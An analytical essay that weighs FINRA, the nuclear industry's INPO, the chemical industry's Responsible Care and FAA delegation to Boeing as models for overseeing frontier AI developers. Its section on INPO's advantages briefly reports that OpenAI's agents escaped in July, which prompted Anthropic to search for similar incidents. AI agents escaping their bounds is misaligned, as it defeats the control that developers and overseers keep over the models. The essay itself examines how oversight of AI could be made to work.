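Brokers policed one another long before the government regulated them. In 1791 a group of New York traders agreed on fourteen rules and barred anyone who broke them from dealing with the rest, according to the history in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee the stock exchanges. But much trading happened off the exchanges, through informal networks of dealers that the SEC wasn't equipped to regulate. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form associations that would police their own members under SEC supervision. The first, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's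 enforcement arm to form FINRA.

The SEC began as a fairly distant supervisor. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" but preferably never use it. Congress gave the SEC more control in 1975, and since then the association has needed the SEC's approval to change its rules, which the SEC can also delete or rewrite. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all securities firms. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by Joseph Hoefer, a lobbying firm's AI officer, cites this history as a reason to start an AI body on a voluntary basis. This history is also a warning, because membership remained voluntary for 44 years.

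FINRA gets no federal money. Its members pay fees, and its *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of about $1.62 billion for 2026. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, but it doesn't appear to depend on them. According to FINRA (2026), its budget assumes no fines, and its board must approve any spending of fine money, which is restricted to a limited list of purposes. Fines and surrendered profits came to $75.6 million in 2024, less than 5% of the revenue projected for 2026. There is more reason to worry about pressure to regulate too lightly. In 2025 the board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, about twice the 2024 total of fines and surrendered profits (FINRA, 2026). Rebates give members a direct interest in keeping the regulator's costs low, though they don't prove that its regulation is lax.

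FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The sitting board appoints the public governors, and member firms elect some of the industry ones. The public seats exist largely because of a scandal. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. NASD was supposed to police these dealers but hadn't stopped them. Thomas notes that the SEC then required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

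### One case, from inspection to appeal

Frank Black owned and ran Southeast Investments, a brokerage in Charlotte, North Carolina. The firm's procedures required him to inspect the offices where its brokers worked. SEC staff found problems with these inspections in 2011, and FINRA examined the firm in 2012 to see if he had fixed them. Black produced documents recording visits to four brokers. Two FINRA examiners called the four brokers, who had all left the firm, and each broker said that Black had never inspected their office.

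According to FINRA's *Decision Dismissing Remanded Causes of Action* (2025), the enforcement staff filed a complaint in September 2015 accusing Black of fabricating documents, giving false testimony and failing to keep business emails. A year later, ten witnesses testified before a FINRA hearing panel. One, an examiner, mentioned notes she had taken during the telephone calls. Black's lawyers had never seen the notes, and the panel refused to order the staff to hand them over. In March 2017 the panel barred Black from the industry and fined his firm $73,000 over the inspections, with another $170,000 in fines for the other failings.

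Black appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body. The Council ordered the staff to produce the notes, but the staff had lost them and handed over emails and a memo summarising the calls instead. In May 2019 the Council upheld the bar and cut the other fines to $73,500.

Black then appealed to the SEC, which declined to suspend the bar during the appeal and didn't decide the case until December 2023. It upheld the email fines but threw out the bar, because Black's lawyers could have used the missing summaries to challenge the four brokers at the hearing. FINRA dropped the inspection charges in June 2025, when it could compel only one of the four to testify. A federal appeals court had refused to hear Black's challenge to the email fines because the case wasn't finished. In January 2026 the SEC therefore reissued that part of its decision, in *Order Denying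 Motion to Dismiss and Reissuing Previous Opinion and Order* (2026), so that a court could review it. The case, which concerns events that began in 2010, was back before the appeals court in July.

The SEC did its job as supervisor by overturning a penalty that FINRA had obtained unfairly. But Black spent four and a half years under that penalty, and nobody is now likely to establish whether he forged the records. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which litigates against federal agencies, filed a brief on his side. In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), the group complains that FINRA works without real government supervision and that the SEC is slow. The second complaint fits this case better, since the SEC was responsible for the longest single delay.

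### FINRA's record

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these figures for its enforcement work:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits | $60.7m | $97.9m | $64.4m | $103.2m | $75.6m |
| Restitution to customers | $25.2m | $47.0m | $26.2m | $7.5m | $24.0m |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
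| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

Over the five years, FINRA barred 1,102 people and expelled 19 firms. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found that disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, to 431, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The same analysis found that restitution fell by 35%, to about $15 million (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*). Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or weaker policing, and we can't tell which from the totals.

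It matters more whom FINRA punishes, and how. In June 2026 it expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm with nine brokers that was "already dead in the water", as Kelly (2026) put it in *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*. UBS paid a $20 million fine for failures in its money-laundering controls, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*. Executives of small brokerages have complained for years that FINRA picks on firms without the resources to fight back, InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, says instead that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply. They could both be right, because a penalty that closes a nine-broker firm has no practical equivalent for a bank with millions of customers.

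Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Bennett and adds an example of a power left unused. FINRA gained the authority to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", and in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought that at least 13 firms deserved it. (SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it isn't a neutral judge.)

FINRA's worst failures involved two enormous frauds, which a special committee of its board reviewed in 2009. Allen Stanford's bank in Antigua sold about $7 billion in certificates of deposit, many of them through a brokerage that was a FINRA member. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned NASD, FINRA's predecessor, that the certificates might be fraudulent. Staff didn't pursue the warnings far enough, partly because they doubted that an offshore bank's certificates counted as securities. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member,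 and Madoff had chaired Nasdaq when NASD owned it. He ran his fraud through an advisory business, and FINRA has no authority over investment advisers, though the committee thought examiners had missed some facts that should have prompted more questions. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, did have that authority and had received detailed complaints about Madoff since 1992. It also missed the fraud, so having a supervisor doesn't guarantee that a self-regulator's mistakes will be caught.

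FINRA's lack of authority over investment advisers still matters because 331,802 of its registered representatives, more than half the total, were also investment advisers at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. An AI body might have the same problem if it could inspect a company's released models but not those used internally.

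The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested how well the industry as a whole disciplines its members. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), they used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to collect the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. Misconduct included regulatory penalties, customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, and dismissals after allegations. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

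This measure is imperfect because firms sometimes settle weak claims to save legal costs. The study also can't show that a government regulator would have done better. Still, FINRA had the list of repeat offenders, as did the firms that hired them.

BrokerCheck also omits some complaints, because brokers can ask arbitrators to erase them. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob's *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) found that brokers who had succeeded in getting complaints erased were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. Since 2023, all three randomly selected arbitrators have had to agree before recommending that a complaint be erased. Some brokers go to court instead. The plaintiff in *McBride v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) was a broker who had sued FINRA to remove five customer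 complaints made since 2008.

Customers have a related complaint about arbitration. Most brokerage contracts send disputes to FINRA's arbitrators rather than to a court, so customers bring their claims in a forum run by an organisation that brokerages fund. In 2026, FINRA asked for comments on modernising its arbitration rules, and brokerages such as Berthel Fisher (2026) replied.

### Why a private regulator needs a supervisor

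In American law, the private nondelegation doctrine limits the power that Congress can give a private organisation. The organisation can help to regulate only "as an aid" to a government agency, which must be able to approve, reject or change its decisions. For FINRA, that agency is the SEC. The question in the Alpine case was whether an SEC review that comes after the penalty is enough.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, replaced a $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month, a 600-fold increase. In 2022 a FINRA panel found this and other charges unreasonable, ordered Alpine to stop charging them and to repay customers, and voted to expel it. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold, and sued FINRA, arguing that it was unconstitutional. FINRA then alleged more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, and began a faster procedure under which an expulsion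 would take effect immediately.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA couldn't use its fast-track process to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. The court reasoned that FINRA can return a fine if the SEC later disagrees, but a brokerage that has been shut for months can't simply reopen. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend the expulsion, but the SEC grants such requests at its discretion and without deciding whether the expulsion was justified. The ruling was preliminary and covered only fast-track expulsions.

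FINRA changed its rules to comply. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge on 2 June 2025, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole lawsuit in April 2026, holding that FINRA is a private body and subordinate to the SEC "at every turn". Alpine would have to take its claim that firms facing penalties are entitled to a jury directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer said Alpine would appeal, Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports. Alpine has separately asked the SEC to overturn the original expulsion and filed its brief in July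 2025.

The jury question could do FINRA more damage. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must take certain fraud cases to a jury when it seeks fines, and brokers now want jury trials in FINRA cases too. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents one of these brokers, reports in *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (2026) that a majority of a Sixth Circuit panel acknowledged a likely violation but held that it couldn't act because the broker hadn't raised the point with the SEC first. In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines, arguing that it was "futile" to go to the SEC first, according to Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026).

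The constitutional problem in the Alpine ruling arose because federal law made membership a condition of doing business, which turned expulsion into a legal ban. Stock exchanges were investigating, fining and expelling members before Congress was involved, and a private club can generally do so without government oversight. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could therefore operate without a government overseer as long as companies are free to stay out. If Congress required the Authority's approval before a company could release a model, a government agency would need the power to review the Authority's decisions, and would probably have to review a refusal before it took effect.

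A supervisor may add little if it reviews only the record that the private body produced. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other challenges to FINRA, told Financial Planning that SEC review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on the record from FINRA's own proceedings. Black's case partly counters this criticism. The SEC reversed FINRA because of a gap in that record, though it found the gap only because an examiner happened to mention her notes.

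### Thomas's design for an AI version

In July 2026 Thomas filled in many of the details that Google and Hassabis had left out. Under his proposal, every frontier developer would have to join the self-regulator. The supervising agency, which he would build from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would define "frontier" so that members couldn't choose a definition that suited them.

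In April, Thomas wanted each member company to have its own seat on the board. He now prefers that the members jointly elect a smaller number of industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mostly hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would be staggered and last more than four years. These terms and the removal rule are meant to protect the board from the White House, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

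Thomas's method for choosing the independent governors is less convincing. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the votes of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. The supervisor could veto the winner. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the industry respects, but on a board with ten industry seats, as at FINRA, five industry governors could block any candidate by withholding their votes. A candidate known for tough enforcement would probably never be approved, and the independent majority might consist of people the companies are comfortable with. The committee could consult industry governors without giving them a veto.

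The rulemaking section is stronger. Thomas expects a private body, if left alone, to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. The federal energy regulator can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject, but can't do much if the proposal is poor. The SEC can rewrite its SROs' rules. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, so it could request a rule by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the response was late or inadequate. To stop a politicised agency from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to listed subjects, require it to give reasons, and let the courts settle disputes.

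Under Thomas's proposal, the body's examiners would be separate from the people who design the tests, and they could audit anything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If they found that a company had skipped a required test on a model it was using internally, they would first try to agree on a remedy with the company. If that failed, the body would hold a formal hearing, and the company could appeal to the board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court. The body could order extra testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor would handle the worst violations, with large fines or the suspension of a released model. If the body did nothing, the supervisor could act directly, and it could also punish the body for failing to enforce.

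All this requires a statute. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary, antitrust-exempt agreement among the companies.

### Two objections from the right

The Cato Institute thinks a FINRA for AI would gradually turn into the slow federal agency its supporters want to avoid, because a private body that can keep a model off the market needs close supervision to satisfy the Constitution, which brings approvals, appeals and delay. Cato would prefer several small private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the subject. An evaluator for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. The government would either keep the power to compel disclosure, impose sanctions and issue bans, or promptly review such decisions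 before they took effect.

Thomas already leaves the heaviest penalties to the supervisor, so the two proposals are closer on this point than they look. Splitting the body up also has drawbacks. A single model can pose both risks, several evaluators would compete for the same few experts, and, as the Institute concedes, developers might steer their models towards the most lenient evaluator. The Institute's better idea is to set deadlines for the government too. Thomas sets deadlines for the private body to write rules, but none for the supervisor to decide an appeal. The SEC took four and a half years to decide Black's appeal, and new AI models appear every few months.

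The other objection, if correct, would rule out any version of a FINRA-like AI regulator. Morgan (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, or someone acting under the president's authority, to appoint officials who wield significant executive power, and nobody appoints FINRA's governors or examiners that way. More SEC review wouldn't fix this, because the defect would be in how those officials are appointed.

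Judge Howell rejected this argument in April, and the D.C. Circuit has not ruled on it. For now it is a minority view with some chance of success. If it succeeded, Congress could save an AI body by having the president appoint its board, but the board would then lose its independence from the White House, which is Thomas's main reason for wanting a private body.

### Where AI differs from brokerage

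FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas sees this as an advantage, because a frontier laboratory couldn't hide the way Madoff did among thousands of brokerages. He also expects members to want their rivals inspected, since some company will always gain from the enforcement of any given rule. But the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and for years they all kept to a pricing practice that profited them. AI companies might likewise tolerate weak testing if strict testing would delay them all.

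A small membership also makes the strongest penalties hard to use. FINRA can expel a nine-broker firm and few customers will notice, but suspending a leading AI model would disrupt millions of people and the businesses that depend on it. A company would therefore usually face Thomas's lighter penalties, and Bennett's complaint about cheap fines applies to them. Extra testing might deter companies if it delayed a release, but closer monitoring alone probably wouldn't.

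An AI body would also find violations harder to measure than FINRA does. FINRA could judge Alpine's charges against a guideline, in use since 1943, that treats commissions above 5% as generally unreasonable. No comparable figure defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much. For the first few years, an AI body could defend its penalties more easily if it punished companies for skipping tests, hiding results or breaking their own published commitments. Those violations are closer to the false records and missing emails in Black's case.

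Egan, Matvos and Seru could check the industry's discipline because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and the public can follow Black's case because FINRA publishes its decisions, including the embarrassing ones. An AI body would have to withhold some of its findings, and Thomas's design has no rules about what the body must publish. Outsiders could check discipline in the AI industry as the three economists did for brokers only if the body published at least the name of each company it penalized, the rule the company broke and the penalty.

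## Industry peer bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

The American nuclear industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), publishes much less than FINRA and keeps its ratings of power plants secret. It has no legal authority, and its directors are executives of the companies it inspects. It probably still made nuclear plants safer, with help from an insurer and from a government regulator that could close plants. The chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care, began without such help, and its members reduced their pollution no faster than companies that did not join.

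### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By April a committee of eight senior executives was directing the electricity companies' response, according to a National Academies volume. President Carter appointed an inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, which called for strict federal standards and said that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence".

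Accounts differ on whether the nuclear industry created INPO before or after the Kemeny report's recommendation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, dates its creation to two months after the recommendation. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says nuclear companies incorporated it before the report came out.

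Either way, they had good reason to act. Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) to describe how the industry changed. Officials told him that each utility had once behaved like an "island unto itself". After Three Mile Island, they saw that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, hence the book's title. They also had money at stake because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made plant owners each other's insurers, as the blogger Jack Devanney points out.

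### How the peer reviews work

As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and spent two more on site, where they watched staff do simulator exercises. Writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president took up to another two weeks. The plant then had to say how it would fix the problems, and INPO followed up on the worst performers and arranged help for them.

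INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year the chief executives of all 26 utilities met in a private room, where INPO's president told them every site's grade. About 40% of the grades were 1s, another 40 to 50% were 2s, and most of the rest were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

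Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual run by the plant owners, also used the grades to set premiums, charging plants with better grades less. It could look at the grades but not keep copies. INPO membership was legally voluntary, but leaving would have been hard in practice because a utility would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. According to the oil spill commission, none had ever tried, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed ending coverage for one that did.

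INPO made its reputation with its handling of Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO disliked the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more letters. Eventually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO called it seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

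INPO had been pressing the company since 1984, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. The case is therefore weaker evidence of INPO's power than its supporters suggest. INPO did very well at giving the regulator a reason to act and then stopping the company from getting away with a weak recovery plan.

Rees also credits the regulator with much of INPO's success. He calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that INPO could call on if a member would not listen. He adds that there were few companies to organise, and that they competed with one another less than most businesses do because the government regulated electricity. An engineer from one utility could therefore criticise another's plant without either company worrying much about losing customers.

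### How much credit INPO deserves

In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output over a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010, output was around 91%, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. These figures appear in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a report on testimony by Jim Ellis. Ellis thought INPO had contributed to the improvement, though he had an interest in that view as its chief executive at the time.

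It is hard to say how much difference INPO made. Every utility with a nuclear plant belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was changing too, and set up a task force after Three Mile Island to revise basic safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher rules and enforcement, and earlier protest movements whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. The companies also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. INPO now estimates that recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million.

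The best evidence for a separate effect seems to be a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho (2026) describes briefly in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The study modelled INPO's influence on US reactors and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Both measure reliability, and a reliable plant isn't necessarily safe.

### What peer review missed at Davis-Besse

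The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio ran at 99.7% of capacity in 2001 and finished a 500-day run that October, according to *Operational Reactor Safety*, a set of lecture slides by Kadak (2008). Meanwhile, boric acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC explains that cooling water can seep out through cracks in the metal and evaporate, leaving the acid behind. When the damage was discovered in 2002, the hole measured four inches by five and was six inches deep, with only a stainless steel liner remaining beneath it.

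NRC inspectors concluded that signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to spot them, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC announced that the plant was one of the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported the corrosion, according to Lochbaum (2016) in *Rapid Regulator Response*. A task force found the damage preventable and blamed the NRC, FirstEnergy and the wider industry for not following up on other plants' experience (summarised in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs, and Kadak lists INPO among the bodies that failed.

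Only two similar cases had come up before, both in 1987, and the industry didn't expect another. Peer review in general has this weakness, because inspectors borrowed from other plants are good at noticing when a plant falls short of normal practice but less likely to notice a danger their own plants also overlook.

In its confidential report on the affair, INPO blamed FirstEnergy for putting production ahead of safety and warned other utilities that they might have the same problem. The public learned this only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

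### Secret ratings and public trust

The usual argument for secrecy is that plant staff will be more honest with inspectors if their admissions won't be made public. This is plausible. INPO still shares lessons with the rest of the industry without naming the plant, and it notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

But INPO's secrecy has also reduced what the public hears from the government. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. It did find about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. The auditors recommended that the NRC issue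 such notices regardless. They also noted that in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing something similar.

The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. An anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, obtained a set of the reports for 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. INPO had listed 35 problems with staff training and qualifications, of which the NRC had addressed 13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC replied that INPO looks at much more than safety, so its lists are bound to be longer. That is a reasonable answer, but with the reports secret, an ordinary reader had no way to check it. (Nobody independently confirmed that the leaked reports were genuine, either.)

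A body with secret ratings can therefore improve safety without earning public trust. INPO has to convince chief executives, an insurer and a regulator, who all see its findings or can ask about them. The public sees almost nothing and knows that the industry funds INPO, an arrangement the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised as a conflict of interest. People living near a reactor have to rely on the NRC instead, which works as long as the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results.

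That condition is now less secure. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC cuts inspections because INPO's are good, the public has to trust INPO ratings that it can't see.

INPO is also having trouble recruiting new companies. Only one of nine companies in a government programme to start up new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and some see INPO as more red tape.

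### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with a safety programme called Responsible Care, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified its own version in October 1989. The American industry badly needed a better public image. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people, except those living near a plant, didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

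Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices in all. The codes required companies to take certain actions but not to achieve particular results. For example, a member had to work on reducing its waste, but it set its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did.

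Unlike INPO, the chemical association covered only part of its industry, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox made this comparison in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Their sample included 130 Responsible Care member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Most were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

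King and Lenox took each plant's emissions from a federal register of toxic releases. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, dividing the pounds released by the amount that would count as a reportable spill:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of one of the most toxic chemicals therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

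Next they predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a positive score, and one that emitted less got a negative score. They averaged these scores for each company, giving bigger plants more weight, and measured improvement as the fall in the company's score from one year to the next.

Members started out dirtier than other companies of their size and type, and they didn't catch up. In the main company-level comparison, members improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members. The gap is small (yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4) but statistically significant. It was not significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relied on companies that joined or left, and few did. Their data are good evidence that members improved no faster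 than non-members, but only weak evidence that they improved more slowly.

Total emissions showed a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a company could truthfully have advertised both its membership and its falling pollution even if membership had not caused the decline.

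The study would have overstated members' emissions relative to other companies' if members reported theirs more carefully. It also measured only routine emissions, though the programme covered accidents too.

### Later studies and outside certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They adjusted statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

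The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and 0.66 by another. The higher estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. This is questionable, because that pressure might also make a company more careful generally. Even so, both methods suggest that membership helped.

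These results may be compatible. King and Lenox observe that the companies were protecting a shared reputation rather than clean air. An explosion at one plant makes the news and hurts every chemical company, but slightly higher emissions mostly go unnoticed. The members might therefore have worked hardest to prevent the failures that people could see. A voluntary AI body might similarly do more about embarrassing incidents than about risks that build up unnoticed inside the laboratories.

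*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes another problem the programme had by 2002. Laws and regulations required 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer meant much. The association replaced the codes with a new management system and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the study with directly helping the programme to achieve its promise.

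Certification doesn't seem to have fulfilled that promise. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

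The likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the programme set no limit on emissions. A company with modest goals and orderly procedures could be certified. The procedural audits Google has proposed for frontier AI companies have the same weakness.

### Which of INPO's advantages frontier AI has

INPO and Responsible Care both used peer pressure, so it alone can't explain why INPO did better. Responsible Care held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press the laggards to improve. However, the chemical executives were discussing self-assessments, whereas INPO's president read out grades based on weeks of inspection. After a bad grade, a utility could lose money and its executives could lose their jobs. In AI, the planned Standards Authority has no announced penalties, and the White House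 accord has no penalties.

AI companies are somewhat exposed to one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. But AI companies have no common insurer that charges careless ones more, and a laboratory can gain customers when a rival is disgraced, which a nuclear utility mostly couldn't. Rivalry also makes peer inspection harder. The oil spill commission worried that drilling companies would refuse to let competitors' experts see their technology, and AI laboratories have at least as much to protect. An AI body would probably need permanent inspectors, strict limits on when they could join a competitor of a company they had inspected, and industry-level salaries high enough to make up for those limits.

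A backstop regulator is the hardest of INPO's advantages to replace. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated chemical plants but didn't enforce the Responsible Care codes. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", though they say a comparison of two industries can't prove it. The FTC and other American agencies could use their general powers against an AI company, but Congress has not given any of them safety standards for frontier models to enforce. If an AI company ignored a peer body as Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO, the inspectors would have no equivalent of the NRC to call.

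## Government regulators that rely on industry: aircraft and medicines

Even a government regulator with strong legal powers can depend on the companies it oversees. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before it goes on sale. But aircraft makers' employees do much of the FAA's checking, and drug companies provide most of the FDA's money for reviewing drugs. The FAA's dependence on Boeing's staff kept it from understanding dangerous software on the 737 MAX. The drug companies' fees came with deadlines, which may have made the FDA approve some drugs too hastily, though researchers and the agency dispute this.

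### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. Aviation authorities in other countries do this too, partly because the people who design a system usually understand it best.

The FAA used to appoint the people who act on its behalf individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, a system in which it authorises a company instead, and experienced companies choose and manage these people themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, whom it called authorised representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They acted for the FAA, but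 Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

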